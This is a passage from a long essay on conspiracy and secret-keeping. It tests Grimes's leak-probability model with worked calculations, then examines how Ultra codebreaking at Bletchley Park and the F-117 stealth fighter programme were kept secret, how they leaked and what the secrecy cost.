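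Counting whole staffs as holders has the opposite effect. The figure of 30,000 for PRISM is the NSA's entire workforce, and Robbins thinks the true number could have been hundreds or even tens. If 300 people knew, p was about 4 in 10,000. The FBI estimate is just as uncertain. Grimes counted 500 laboratory staff and measured from 1992, when Whitehurst began complaining in writing to his superiors. Measuring from 1932, when the laboratory opened, would cut p to about 2 in 100,000, while counting only the 28 hair analysts most directly involved would raise it to about 4 in 1,000, which is 200 times as high.

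Grimes regards large headcounts as generous to conspirators because they make p smaller. That is true only if p is then applied to the number of people who would actually have known the secret. Grimes used whole staffs here too, including all 411,000 people NASA employed at its peak in 1965. This is consistent only if the same share of employees would have known the secret as in the cases used to estimate p. Hagen suggests that a few hundred people might have been in a position to expose a faked landing.

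Grimes answered this objection in 2021, though only for medicine. He argued that dividing up the knowledge would not protect a medical fraud, because scientists routinely check one another's claims, so outside researchers would either find the fraud or have to join it. This argument is reasonable for published results that others can test, but it has little force for a weapons programme or a company laboratory, where outsiders cannot examine the work. Grimes had accepted in his first paper that in some political or social conspiracies only people with adequate knowledge should count.

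Hagen also disputes the length of the Tuskegee affair. Grimes counted from 1947, when doctors already knew that penicillin cured syphilis, because he held that the study became unethical only then. Hagen replies that the researchers had deceived the men since 1932, and that the question is how long people kept the secret, regardless of whether it was ethical. Counting forty years would lower p to about 2.6 in a million. He adds that one case of 6,700 people keeping a secret for four decades means nobody can dismiss similar theories because of their size. That goes too far, because a precedent shows only that something can happen, and Grimes's own low p already gives such a secret about a one-in-three chance of lasting forty years.

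A stronger objection is that one leak often fails to end a secret. In 2006, seven years before Snowden, the technician Mark Klein alleged that AT&T was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. The NSA employees Thomas Drake and Bill Binney also disclosed parts of what was going on. Hagen notes that these disclosures had little effect because Snowden was the first to supply proof. At Tuskegee, the researchers had published their work in medical journals all along, and Buxtun had tried repeatedly to expose the study before he succeeded.

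The models can account for this with a lower p. If holders talk at a certain rate and only one disclosure in fifty is decisive, p is one fiftieth of that rate. This also answers Robbins's complaint that Grimes's p is absurdly low given how much people gossip, since most gossip exposes nothing. But p then depends on the audience as well as the holder. Newspapers and courts want proof, while a foreign intelligence service may act on a hint, so the same secret can have a low p for the public and a high one for a rival.

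The model also treats holders as alike and p as constant over time. If the three affairs shared one rate of 9 in a million, the chance of an exposure in the FBI's 3,000 holder-years was only about one in forty, so the organizations probably differed in something besides size. Robbins doubts that p stays constant even within one organization, because some secrets matter less as years pass and people guard them less carefully.

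Differences between organizations also distort the record of old secrets. If many secrets had 1,000 holders each, half with Grimes's low p and half with his high one, about 96% of the first half would survive ten years, compared with 9% of the second. More than nine in ten survivors would therefore come from the organizations with the low p. Anyone who studied only the survivors would conclude that secrets become safer with age, even though no individual secret had become safer.

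### Ten thousand people for 29 years

Suppose 10,000 people all keep a secret for 29 years, a total of 290,000 holder-years. These round numbers follow the popular account of Bletchley Park, though its real headcount varied and its secret partly leaked before the best-known disclosure.

At Grimes's low p of 4.09 in a million, the expected number of leaks is 290,000 × 0.00000409, or about 1.2, and the chance of no leaks is exp(−1.2), or about 30%. At the high p of 2.45 in ten thousand, the expected number is about 71, and the chance of no leaks is practically zero.

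The same calculation gives an upper limit on p if nobody leaked. The highest p that still gives a 5% chance of total silence satisfies exp(−290,000p) = 0.05, so the limit is about 3/290,000, or 1 in 100,000. A perfect record would therefore rule out the FBI's rate for this organization, but not the rates from PRISM and Tuskegee, which are below the limit.

The example assumes that all 10,000 people knew enough to give the secret away and lived through the whole period. It also assumes that no leak occurred, not just that nobody noticed one. Finally, it requires that someone chose the case before knowing how it would end, because choosing a secret that people famously kept will produce a low p whatever the true average.

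Coady and Hagen point out that exposure is not the same as failure. Hagen suggests the propaganda for the Iraq war as an example of a secret that came out too late for exposure to matter. The model can account for this by setting t to the time the secret needs to last. If the owner of this secret needed only five years, 50,000 holder-years would be at risk, and the chance of success at the low p would rise from 30% to about 82%. At the high p, a secret with 10,000 holders would have almost no chance of lasting even five years.

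### Compartments, recruited groups and outsiders

The model represents compartmentation as a smaller N. If only some of the 10,000 people know enough to give the secret away, the model gives a very different result for the same 29 years.

| Full holders | Holder-years | Survival at low p | Survival at high p | Upper limit on p if nobody leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 290,000 | about 30% | practically zero | 1 in 100,000 |
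| 1,000 | 29,000 | 89% | less than 0.1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100 | 2,900 | 99% | 49% | 1 in 1,000 |

If 100 people know the full secret, they have a 50% chance of keeping it even if they leak as readily as the FBI estimate implies. The organization's silence is then almost no evidence about its culture. Grimes thinks that conspiracies that stay hidden probably do so more because few people know of them than because their members are unusually discreet.

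The table overstates the benefit of compartmentation for two reasons. It uses a p that Grimes calculated from whole staffs, but people who know the full secret probably leak at a higher rate. It also ignores everyone else, although a patient rival can assemble a secret from fragments. Simmel worried that isolated holders are more likely to talk. In the model, cutting the number of full holders from 10,000 to 1,000 reduces the risk unless each remaining holder becomes more than ten times as likely to leak.

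The assumption of independence fails when people act together. Erickson argued that members of secret groups recruit friends and relatives, so suppose leakers come in groups of four. In the example of 10,000 people, the low p still gives an average of 1.2 leakers, but only 0.3 groups. The chance that no group exists is about 74%, compared with 30% for independent leakers. For the same average number of leakers, more secrets survive, but each failure exposes far more, because four colleagues can hand over four compartments.

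A rival's recruitment campaign or a scandal inside the organization can also raise everyone's p at once. Estimates from quiet years are then a poor guide to the danger, and so is a small N. If a rival has a one-in-ten chance of recruiting the group that runs the programme, the secret has at most a 90% chance of staying safe from that rival, even if everyone else leaks nothing. Records of espionage among cleared staff could provide a separate estimate of p, but they include only the spies who were caught.

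Outsiders add a risk that does not depend on how many people hold the secret. Grimes left them out of the model, noting that they could only make exposure more likely. For a commercial or technical secret, they may account for most of the risk. Suppose competitors have a 20% chance each year of discovering a company's method independently. At Grimes's low p, a thousand employees add about 0.4% a year. Halving the number who know would reduce the total risk by only about one-hundredth, so the company would do better to use the method quickly. At the FBI's rate, the same thousand employees would be a greater risk than the competitors.

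## Ultra: codebreaking kept from Germany in wartime and from the public until the 1970s

Ultra was all the intelligence that Britain and the United States obtained by breaking an enemy's high-level ciphers. Its most famous source was Enigma, a family of German cipher machines. Polish codebreakers had solved an early version in the 1930s. During the war, the Government Code and Cypher School (GC&CS) took over the work on a huge scale at its headquarters, Bletchley Park, a country house in Buckinghamshire. *Bletchley Park and Big Science* (Smith, 2021) quotes a 1944 warning by Gordon Welchman, one of the leading codebreakers, that small improvements in German machines and methods might yet defeat the codebreakers. They had already been unable to read U-boat signals for most of 1942, after the German navy adopted a new version of Enigma. Campbell, in *An Update on the Interpretation of the Ultra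 Documentation*, dates their recovery to December.

### How many people knew

GC&CS had fewer than 200 staff in 1939 and around 10,000 by the end of 1944 (Grey and Sturdy 2006, *Historicising knowledge-intensive organizations*). Smith gives a figure of 8,955 for January 1945. Both counts are for a single date, so the total number of people who ever worked there was higher. Roughly 10,000 others worked for the Y Service, which intercepted the enemy's radio signals and passed them to Bletchley.

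Far fewer people understood the whole operation. By 1945, GC&CS had about 200 Bombes, the machines that searched for Enigma settings. Each needed ten operators to cover 24 hours, so more than 2,000 people worked on this one step, many of them at satellite sites miles from Bletchley. A Y Service operator who took down enciphered Morse could tell that someone wanted the messages, but not whether anyone could read them.

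The list of people who received the results was much shorter. By April 1940, only about 30 officers outside GC&CS and the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS, also called MI6) knew where the material really came from. The number must have grown after Britain began sending decrypts to North Africa in 1941, though Smith gives no later total. Rank did not guarantee a place on the list. *Need to Know and Action-On* (siginthistorian, 2022), an unsigned blog post that draws on internal histories, recounts how Churchill and the head of SIS crossed names off the first list they were given. Some commanders could not even enter listening stations that belonged to their own commands, which the armed forces found hard to accept.

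### Rules inside Bletchley Park

Open University's *The Bletchley Park connection* describes how many of the early recruits came through personal connections or from Oxford and Cambridge. This fits Erickson's account of secret societies, but Bletchley soon grew beyond these circles. By January 1945, more than six in ten of the staff came from the armed forces. The Women's Royal Naval Service supplied 159 people in March 1942 and 2,546 at the peak in the winter of 1944. Earlier friendships can't explain why most of this workforce kept quiet.

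All the staff swore never to talk about their work, and the Official Secrets Act made disclosure a crime. Managers often warned against careless talk and threatened severe consequences. They also divided the work between huts. Hut 6 decrypted German army and air force messages, and Hut 3 translated and interpreted them, but Hut 3 staff could not enter Hut 6. Henry Hayward, the senior security officer, told new arrivals that other people's secrets were a burden they did not need, and that "someone else's secret is never quite so secret as one's own".

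Christopher Grey's *Decoding Organization* (2012) studies how Bletchley Park worked. Lamont's review of the book, *From Bletchley Park to NICE* (2012), highlights its account of a complex organization in which three-quarters of the staff were women, working alongside the famous mathematicians. Smith, drawing on Grey, describes two styles of management. The codebreaking sections, staffed largely by male graduates, kept the informal habits of a university common room, while managers ran the machine sections more like a factory. The same secrecy rules therefore covered people with very different reasons to feel attached to the work, and both groups kept the secret.

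The compartments caused damage. The blog siginthistorian argues that extra protection for decrypts led people to think them more valuable than other intelligence. The section studying German experimental weapons could not get listeners assigned to the air force networks that discussed the V-1 and V-2, because the information there came from unenciphered messages and operators' chat. Huts shared little with one another below the most senior level, although every branch of the German forces used Enigma. The blog also argues that excessive need-to-know probably contributed to a long delay in securing Allied codes in the North Atlantic after decrypts had shown that Germany was reading them.

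Bletchley relaxed the rules where they obstructed the work most. By the end of the war, one section controlled all British interception in the European theatre and told everyone involved in assigning the work what they needed to collect and why. Staff could then decide, for example, that a German reserve unit needed checking only once a week, which freed receivers for other targets. After the war, GCHQ (formerly GC&CS) relied more on vetting its staff and had far fewer internal compartments, but it still strictly limited outsiders' access.

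Staff also talked across compartments. Derek Taunt joined Hut 6 about three months after the Royal Navy sank the battleship Bismarck in May 1941, and colleagues told him that a decrypted message had revealed where the ship was. Many others at Bletchley believed the same story. The historian Ronald Lewin later compared it with the Admiralty's records and concluded that the navy had already worked out the ship's position by the time the decrypts arrived. The gossip spread among people sworn to secrecy and apparently went no further. The story shows how little they could see of what happened to their work after it left Bletchley.

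### Using the intelligence without revealing it

Commanders could have exposed Ultra by acting on it carelessly, even if the staff had kept completely silent. At first, GC&CS disguised decrypts as reports from secret agents, and officials credited some of the best material to Boniface, an invented spy supposedly placed high in the German state. If a report reached the wrong person, it would suggest that Germany had a traitor rather than a broken cipher.

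Frederick Winterbotham, an air force officer in SIS, later organized special units to carry decrypts to field commanders and control how the commanders handled them. Louis Tordella, a senior American codebreaker, was scathing about Winterbotham's account of the war, but Tordella's *The Ultra Secret by F.W. Winterbotham* gives Winterbotham full credit for making this system work.

From 1941, commanders received decrypts "for information" only, so they could not act on them without the originator's permission. To get permission, they needed a plausible second source. siginthistorian gives the example of a decrypt that reveals a supply convoy leaving Sicily for Tunis. If British forces attacked immediately, the enemy might ask how they had known. So the British first sent a reconnaissance aircraft on a route where it and the convoy would see each other. Before attacking, they waited long enough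 for the aircraft to have radioed a report. British commanders accepted that some convoys escaped during the delay and some aircraft were shot down.

Sometimes the British already had a cover for their use of decrypts. In the Battle of Britain, decrypts helped the Royal Air Force decide where to position its fighters, but radar supplied the exact time and place of each raid. Tordella notes that radar also explained the fighters' success so convincingly that it fooled most British officers as well as the Germans.

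Officials also hid the spending. In 1941, they recorded £18,429 for technical staff lent by the Post Office under "free services rendered" in an appendix to its published accounts. Parliament's published estimates openly listed some GC&CS salaries, so anyone could have learned that Britain had a school for codes and ciphers, but officials closely guarded how well it was doing.

### Lapses

William Berry, Viscount Camrose, who owned *The Daily Telegraph*, found out during the war that Boniface was a cover for a large codebreaking operation, but he kept it out of his newspapers. Smith attributes this to his discretion and presumes that officials also appealed to his patriotism. When a local reporter came to ask about two bombs that had fallen on Bletchley Park, staff marched him off the site.

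In February 1945, the magazine *CHESS* reported that a Bletchley team had beaten Oxford University 8–4, and printed a photograph with the players' names. Two of them had represented England at the Buenos Aires Olympiad. An attentive reader might have wondered why such strong players were in a small railway town. No oath covered this kind of clue, since nobody had mentioned codes.

### Why German investigators kept clearing Enigma

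Meyer's *Der Fall WICHER*, an American study of the German inquiries, reports that investigators found evidence in 1939, including decrypts, that Polish codebreakers had been reading Enigma. The captured papers and interrogations did not explain how. The Germans changed some procedures and dropped the matter. At least for Germany, it is therefore too simple to say, as Open University and many others do, that the German, Italian and Japanese forces never suspected how much of their traffic the Allies were reading.

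The Germans had better evidence in 1943. More signs of the Polish success turned up, U-boat operations strongly suggested that the Allies were reading naval Enigma, and an agent in the US Navy Department reported that they were. According to Times Higher Education's *Misplaced trust in signal security* (2007), a review of R. A. Ratcliff's book on the German failure, the U-boat command recorded this warning in August, but little came of it. Meyer describes a security crisis followed by many changes to the machine and its use. By 1944, in his account, the Germans were acting and talking as if they knew the Allies could read Enigma.

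The two versions differ on how seriously the Germans took the warning, but in both they kept the machine. The changes they made did not stop Bletchley from reading their messages. Ratcliff reports in *Delusions of Intelligence* that in March 1944 Bletchley worked on more than 100,000 messages, not counting naval Enigma, and solved the keys for over half of them. The share was 62 percent for air force messages and 30 percent for army messages.

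Several things helped German investigators conclude that Enigma was secure. They thought it unbreakable in practice, and nobody could show them a working method of attack. Procedural changes made old evidence look out of date, and British cover stories gave them other explanations for each loss, such as radar, aircraft or a traitor. The organization of German intelligence also contributed. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *Delusions of Intelligence*, Ratcliff argues that German agencies competed for scarce resources and became unwilling to share information. An investigator who saw only one service's losses could explain them away more easily than someone who saw them all. According to the book's description at the bookseller Abbey's, all of the many internal inquiries certified the ciphers as secure.

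British discipline deserves only part of the credit for keeping Ultra from Germany. A German agent learned the secret in the middle of the war, but it survived because his superiors did not act decisively on his report. If Germany had had one strong cipher-security office, it might have replaced Enigma that autumn.

### What the Soviet Union learned

Britain never officially shared the secret with Stalin, but John Cairncross, a translator at Bletchley Park, passed decrypts to Moscow. He worked there in 1942 and 1943, and accounts of his spying usually centre on decrypts about German air force units before the battle of Kursk in July 1943. Because he handled finished text, the separation between huts may have limited what he could reveal about methods, but each decrypt was proof that the codebreaking had succeeded.

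Other Soviet agents were close enough to learn about codebreaking. Kim Philby, who worked for SIS, used to visit the GC&CS office in London that broke diplomatic codes, according to *Policing the Past* (Aldrich, 2004), a study of how the British government managed the history of its secret services. When Philby published his memoirs from Moscow in 1968, with the KGB's encouragement, he mentioned neither that office nor Ultra.

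This theft did not help Germany, since Moscow wanted Germany to keep using Enigma. The British later identified and dismissed Cairncross but never prosecuted him. The oath, the huts and the recipient list did not stop him, because he had lawful access and had decided to pass the material on before anyone had reason to watch him. Relying on personal and university ties was also poor protection against a group of spies who had come through Cambridge.

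### Managing the history after 1945

GCHQ wanted to hide its wartime success forever. It expected to use the same methods against future enemies, and it feared that Germans who learned of the codebreaking would claim that they had not been fairly beaten, as nationalists had after 1918. In July 1945, the Joint Intelligence Committee, which coordinated British intelligence, agreed that nobody must ever disclose Ultra. Its members doubted that this was possible, because any historian who compared British and German records would notice that Allied commanders had often reacted faster than reports from spies could explain.

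Because locking up the files was not enough, officials also gave the public a detailed history of the war with Ultra removed, as Aldrich shows. They told some official historians about Ultra, made them sign a promise to conceal it, and had others review their drafts. Campbell adds that most official historians never learned of it. The system was running by November 1947. Ministers, generals and diplomats had to remove the subject from their memoirs, and even Churchill agreed in 1948 to paraphrase his wartime telegrams, because the exact wording might help the Soviets break other messages from the same day. Donald McLachlan had to cut every reference to Ultra from his 1968 book on naval intelligence, which came out with asterisks marking the gaps.

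The controls worked least well on people at the top. In 1950, the former minister Duff Cooper published a novel based closely on Operation Mincemeat, in which British intelligence floated a corpse towards Spain with false invasion plans. Officials investigated Cooper but took no action against him. Ewen Montagu, who had run the operation and was under orders to deny it, then pressed them to either prosecute Cooper or let Montagu publish his own book. They gave in, and the book appeared in 1953 without mentioning Ultra. This fits Pozen's prediction that senior people who disclose secrets face less punishment than their juniors.

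### Who spoke first

The popular claim that nobody said anything before 1974 is wrong. Aldrich and Campbell between them supply the order of events.

| Year | Publication or release | What became public |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | American inquiry into Pearl Harbor | The United States had broken Japanese diplomatic codes |
| 1967 | Book in Polish by Władysław Kozaczuk | Polish codebreakers had solved Enigma |
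| 1972 | J. C. Masterman's *The Double-Cross System* | Britain had controlled German agents; Ultra not mentioned |
| 1973 | Book in French by Gustave Bertrand | Support for the Polish account of Enigma |
| 1974 | Winterbotham's *The Ultra Secret* | Britain had read German ciphers throughout much of the war |
| 1977 | First decrypts at the Public Record Office | The messages themselves |

The 1946 disclosure dismayed British officials, because they expected someone to ask next about German codes. Kozaczuk's book had few readers outside Poland, and Bertrand's attracted little attention. Masterman gave careful readers a strong hint by describing how Britain controlled German agents for several years. That control would have been very hard to sustain without a reliable way to check what the agents' German masters believed.

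Masterman had run the committee that controlled these agents. When MI5, the domestic security service, threatened him with prosecution, he arranged to publish in the United States, where the Official Secrets Act did not apply. Alec Douglas-Home, the foreign secretary and a former student of Masterman's at Oxford, blocked the prosecution.

Campbell emphasizes that Winterbotham broke an oath of lifelong secrecy that he had himself administered to wartime recruits. But Smith and Open University record that the government let him publish, so his book was closer to a tolerated disclosure than a leak. Officials had several reasons to relent. In 1968, they had already planned to release wartime records in 1972 and some codebreaking files soon afterwards. Philby's memoirs had made British intelligence look incompetent, and Burke Trend, the cabinet secretary, wanted the public to hear about a success.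 In 1971, the prime minister, Edward Heath, approved work on an official history of wartime intelligence, which began to appear in 1979.

Even then, the government released only part of the secret. In November 1977, Andrew complained in *The secrets Whitehall will not reveal* that researchers could read German messages from 1941 but not Russian ones from 1921. Many technical details of Colossus, an early computer built for Bletchley, also remained classified.

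### Explaining the long silence

The oath and the law clearly mattered to many people. Several Bletchley veterans had something to tell but published their accounts only after Winterbotham's book appeared. But the oath and the habits of the wartime generation can't fully explain the silence, although Aldrich thinks that journalists who had served in the war were slower to pry into secret work than younger ones.

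Members of the Special Operations Executive (SOE), which supported sabotage and resistance in occupied Europe, published many memoirs in the first decade after the war. They belonged to the same generation as the codebreakers and worked for the same government, which in 1949 refused even SOE's former head permission to write a history. The nature of their work probably explains why they published so much sooner than the codebreakers. Sabotage was visible, SOE recruited many people without checking their backgrounds, and foreign resistance movements were keen to publish their own exploits. Codebreaking left no visible damage and had few foreign partners with a story to tell. Accounts from two of those partners, Poland and France, came out before any British one.

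The government wanted Ultra kept secret after the war because the methods were still in use. Several countries, especially in Africa, went on using Enigma or similar machines for diplomatic messages, which Britain and the United States read. This doesn't explain why thousands of former staff obeyed, since few of the women who had operated Bombes would have known that the methods were still in use. Aldrich reports a suggestion that Ultra became less worth hiding in the 1970s as these machines wore out. Even then, some practising codebreakers thought the secret worth keeping. Tordella, in a review that the CIA kept classified until 1996, feared that Winterbotham's book would let foreign governments estimate how good Western codebreakers were and lead them to change their ciphers. He was relieved that the book contained so many mistakes.

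Vetting of books and memoirs kept the subject out of print but could not stop private talk, and the secret was never fully kept among the well connected. Sir John Slessor, a former head of the Royal Air Force, had been urging the government for twenty years to lift the ban. Aldrich thinks the historian Herbert Butterfield probably knew too, because Butterfield warned readers in 1951 that governments hand historians the key to every drawer but one. Nobody can establish how much ordinary veterans told their families, so the 29 years of silence show only that no disclosure reached a large audience.

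Outsiders' lack of curiosity may have helped keep Ultra secret as much as insiders' discipline did. Historians had known since 1946 that the Americans had read Japanese codes, and they could compare both sides' records from Europe, yet they did not work out what had happened or know that there was a secret to look for. The journalist Anthony Cave Brown came closest. He went through the private papers of retired commanders, which officials found much harder to control than their own files, and in 1966 a Cabinet Office official warned colleagues to watch him "like a hawk". He had probably discovered Ultra by the time Winterbotham published, and his own book followed in 1975.

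## The F-117: a stealth aircraft developed and flown in secret

The F-117 was an American attack aircraft, usually called the stealth fighter, with flat, angled surfaces that made it very hard to detect by radar. It was neither fast nor especially agile, so it depended on the enemy noticing it too late. Unlike Ultra, this secret was an object about the size of an F-15 fighter that people had to fly, refuel and repair. The Skunk Works, a Lockheed division in Burbank, California, that had earlier built the U-2 spy plane for the CIA, built the F-117.

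### From demonstrator to squadron

Lockheed's older secrets nearly kept it out of the competition to design a stealth aircraft. In 1974, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, asked for proposals for a small stealthy fighter. It did not invite Lockheed, which had reduced radar reflections on CIA aircraft but could not discuss that work. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Skunk Works Fielded Stealth* (1992), the company could bid only after the CIA allowed it to disclose a few details. Lockheed Martin dates the resulting contract for two test aircraft, known as Have Blue, to April 1976.

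Much of the science behind the F-117 was already public. *What America Learned About Democracy When It Gained Stealth* (Collier, 2026) describes how Northrop applied Ufimtsev's published theory in unclassified research, which the Air Force then made available to Northrop's rival, Lockheed. The Pentagon did not impose its strictest controls until 1977.

That autumn the Skunk Works had to test Have Blue's engines about 300 yards from the main runway of Burbank's airport. Workers rolled the aircraft out after dark, parked a trailer on each side, hung canvas across one end and returned the aircraft to the hangar before dawn. Ben Rich, who ran the Skunk Works, tells this story in his memoir, which *Development of the First Stealth Fighter* (Greenspun, 2016) quotes at length.

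Have Blue first flew on 1 December 1977 at Groom Lake, the Nevada test site also called Area 51, according to an Air Force account by Ponder, *December 1st is an historic day for “stealth” fighters*. Lockheed received the F-117 contract in November 1978. The F-117 first flew on 18 June 1981, and its first unit became operational on 26 October 1983, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Black Jet*. The Pentagon confirmed the aircraft's existence on 10 November 1988, more than seven years after its first flight.

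### How the special access programme worked

The Pentagon ran the F-117 as a special access programme, with its own access list. The Pentagon acknowledges some of these programmes but classified even the existence of this one. It funded the work through classified contracts, and Collier reports that only eight members of Congress knew of the stealth programmes. A team of six Air Force officers monitored Lockheed's work.

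Lockheed's workforce on the aircraft grew from about 75 people to a few thousand, and some 500 suppliers contributed parts. Each worker needed a clearance, which took several months. While they waited, workers were kept in a large shop called "the icebox", where they made parts that revealed nothing about the aircraft. Even cleared workers learned little. Rich had drawings redone to remove serial numbers, and he recalled that most of the people he hired did not know they were building a fighter, or whether they would build ten or fifty.

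The Air Force based the aircraft at Tonopah, a remote airfield in central Nevada, and flew them only at night. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Secret Doings at Tonopah* (1993) describes how Al Whitley, one of the first pilots, had to accept the job without knowing what it was or consulting his wife. For months he believed that his unit tested equipment for the A-7, an ageing attack aircraft. Commanders told pilots the truth one at a time, when they judged each man ready.

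The A-7 provided a cover story for the unit's existence and served as a training aircraft, with a cockpit that resembled the one planned for the F-117. According to *Nighthawk helps shape PJ legacy*, a page from the Air Force Office of Special Investigations, many early pilots told friends and relatives they flew F-5s, which were used as enemy aircraft in exercises.

Most of Tonopah's 2,500 inhabitants flew in from Nellis by airliner on Monday and went home on Friday. Many people at Nellis knew what the flights were for and did not discuss it. Including Lockheed's staff, several thousand people must have known that a secret aircraft existed, though far fewer understood how well it evaded radar. The size of the full access list is unclear.

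### What the secrecy cost

Security added 25 percent to the cost of Have Blue, according to Rich's memoir as summarized in bbnotes' *Book Summaries*, one reader's notes on the book. The two demonstrators still cost only $30 million, because Lockheed used parts from existing aircraft. Development costs for the F-117 later grew by 53 percent. The Air Force listed slow security clearances, inflation and a shortage of aerospace workers among the programme's problems, so secrecy accounts for an unknown share of that growth.

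Secrecy also removed some expenses, since the Skunk Works had few officials to satisfy. *Application of F-117 Acquisition Strategy to Other Programs* (Smith, Shulman and Leonard, 1996) recommended that other programmes follow the F-117's in giving more authority to the office in charge and writing very few performance requirements into the contract. Both practices depend on trust between the government and the contractor, but not on secrecy.

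Two pilots died in F-117 crashes, in July 1986 and October 1987. The Air Force found that spatial disorientation, in which a pilot loses track of which way the aircraft is pointing, contributed to both. Darkness makes disorientation more likely. The F-117 was meant to attack at night, so its pilots would have trained in the dark even without the secrecy, but secrecy kept them from first getting used to the unfamiliar aircraft in daylight.

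The secrecy was also hard on families. For five years Ann Whitley knew only that her husband left early on Monday and came back on Friday, and that she must not ask where he had been. She learned of the aircraft from the television news while sitting next to him, and he still could not explain.

Secrecy also kept the aircraft from people who could have used it or planned around it. At Nellis, only the two-star general commanding the Fighter Weapons Center knew the unit's real mission, so other squadrons could not rehearse with the F-117 or build tactics around it. Richelson (2013) records that the Air Force nearly sent it to bomb Libya in 1986, but Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, was reluctant to reveal it. Even American intelligence analysts lacked good information. They illustrated a Top Secret 1985 estimate of Soviet reactions to stealth with a drawing from the magazine *Aviation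 Week*, whose guess at the fighter's shape was badly wrong.

### The announcement of 1980

In June 1978, Benjamin Schemmer, editor of the *Armed Forces Journal*, wrote a fairly detailed article on stealth from unclassified sources but withheld it at the Pentagon's request. Two years later other journalists had the story, and on 14 August 1980 the *Washington Post* published an article that William Perry, the Pentagon's head of research, thought had made it impossible to keep the programme's existence secret. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, confirmed at a press conference on 22 August that the programme existed.

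Brown and Perry told Congress that they wanted a "firebreak", meaning that they would admit stealth existed but protect the technical details more strictly. Perry had already warned that the secret could not last much longer, because the Pentagon was briefing more and more officials, legislators and contractors. The House Armed Services Committee's *Leaks of Classified National Defense Information* (1981) rejected this defence. Its investigators concluded that Brown had made the announcement to improve the administration's image in an election year, and that official confirmation was far more useful to Moscow than rumours.

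The committee had good reason to be suspicious. Perry had called Schemmer on 18 August and offered him information to publish, and Schemmer had objected that releasing it was irresponsible. Months later, the Justice Department was still trying to find out whether the earlier leaks had been authorized. This is the confusion between planted stories and real leaks that Pozen describes.

Still, later events support Perry on the narrower question of whether the details would stay secret. Brown had spoken of a bomber, and the fighter made its first flight ten months later without the public knowing. The F-117 remained a deep secret even though stealth had become a shallow one.

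### A fighter that everyone had heard of

The F-117 programme did not stay deeply secret for long. After the July 1986 crash near Bakersfield, California, the Air Force closed off the site and refused to name the aircraft, which suggested there was something to hide. By the end of the programme's secret years, the public had a mixture of correct and incorrect information about the aircraft.

| Subject | What the public knew before November 1988 |
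|---|---|
| Stealth research | The Pentagon had confirmed it in August 1980 |
| A stealth fighter | Newspapers reported it, but the Pentagon did not acknowledge it |
| Its base | The *Sacramento Bee* described Tonopah in 1986 |
| The number in service | The *Washington Post* reported about 50 in 1986, roughly twice the true figure |
| Its name | The press called it the "F-19", which was wrong |
| Its shape | Magazines and a toy company published guesses |
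| Its radar performance | Technical details remained classified |

The toy company was Testor, which sold a plastic kit of an imagined "F-19" in a box marked "top secret". Mental Floss' *The ’80s Toy That Was Considered a Threat to National Security* recounts that Representative Ron Wyden held up the model at a hearing in July 1986 and complained that toy buyers were getting something he was not allowed to see. The sleek model looked little like the real aircraft, but Wyden could not know that, and anyone who did could not tell him without revealing part of the secret. Such wrong guesses probably protected the F-117, because readers could not tell which reports were accurate.

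### The missing Lockheed documents

The hearing was about Lockheed employees' reports to Congress that the company was losing track of classified papers. GAO's *Information Security* (1986), a report by Congress's auditors, confirmed that an inventory of about 40,000 secret and top secret items had turned up 1,460 discrepancies. The auditors had agreed not to name the programme, but congressional sources told the *Washington Post* that it was the stealth fighter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lockheed Admits Security ‘Lapse’ on Secret Data* (1986).

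A second inventory was worse, with 4,343 discrepancies, according to GAO's *Information Security* (1987). Lockheed considered 586 of them unresolved, but the Pentagon's representative at the plant counted 2,192 because he did not accept Lockheed's claim that staff had accidentally destroyed another 1,461 documents. The auditors had already found that some employees signed destruction certificates a year or two after the documents were supposedly destroyed, and that others signed them before destroying anything.

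Rich called all this a bureaucratic mess. In his account, staff had properly shredded the missing documents but failed to record the date. He also admitted that, when the investigators came, he rushed to collect cartons of papers from the garage of his predecessor, Kelly Johnson. Johnson had run the Skunk Works on informal secrecy. He never stamped papers as classified, because he thought a stamp would make people curious. Instead, he kept sensitive papers inside the building, though some evidently ended up in his garage. This approach may work for a small group of trusted colleagues, but it leaves no way to find out later what has gone missing.

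The auditors found that Lockheed handled documents better on its ordinary classified work than on its special access contracts. The Defense Investigative Service inspected the ordinary work twice a year, but special access contracts were exempt. When the auditors proposed ending the exemption in 1983, the Pentagon objected, partly because inspections would increase the number of people with access. Bok's warning applies here because the secrecy had shut out the people most likely to notice that the protection was failing.

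The government cut Lockheed's progress payments on the fighter by 30 percent until the company improved. The Los Angeles Times' *Missing Stealth Data Believed Not in Soviet Hands* reports that Donald Hicks, a Pentagon under-secretary, told Congress he had no sign that any document had reached an outsider but could not rule it out. One employee did take stealth plans home. Papers Past's *Pentagon holds back ‘stealth’ progress cash* reports that he wanted to impress his girlfriend, and that she turned him in.

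### Thomas Cavanagh

Thomas Cavanagh, a Northrop engineer with heavy debts, tried to sell documents to the Soviet Union late in 1984. He worked on the B-2 bomber, not the F-117. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reports that he contacted the Soviet consulate in San Francisco and the embassy in Washington. FBI agents posing as Soviets answered him. He asked for $25,000 and then tried to negotiate payments of up to $30,000 a month. In May 1985 a judge sentenced him to life in prison, as the Los Angeles Times reported the next day.

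Northrop's controls did not stop him from removing blueprints and documents from the plant before he tried to sell them. He failed because he approached his buyers directly. The Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Northrop Man Admits Spy Charges* reports that some of the evidence came from foreign-intelligence surveillance, so the FBI was presumably watching one of the places he contacted. A recruit whom Soviet officers had found and trained would have been much harder to catch.

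### What Moscow knew

The Soviet Union had access to Ufimtsev's theory, Brown's announcement and American press reports. According to Richelson, the CIA judged that the Soviets had no stealth programme in the 1970s but probably stepped up their research in the early 1980s. Ufimtsev later told the historian Peter Westwick, whom Collier quotes, that the Soviet military had shown no interest even after his institute tried applying the theory to aircraft.

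Less is known about what Moscow learned of the F-117 itself. The American estimates do not establish whether Soviet satellites photographed the aircraft, whether any of the missing papers reached a Soviet officer, or whether a spy in the programme escaped detection. The claim that the design stayed secret from Moscow rests mainly on the lack of evidence to the contrary.

### Why the shape stayed secret

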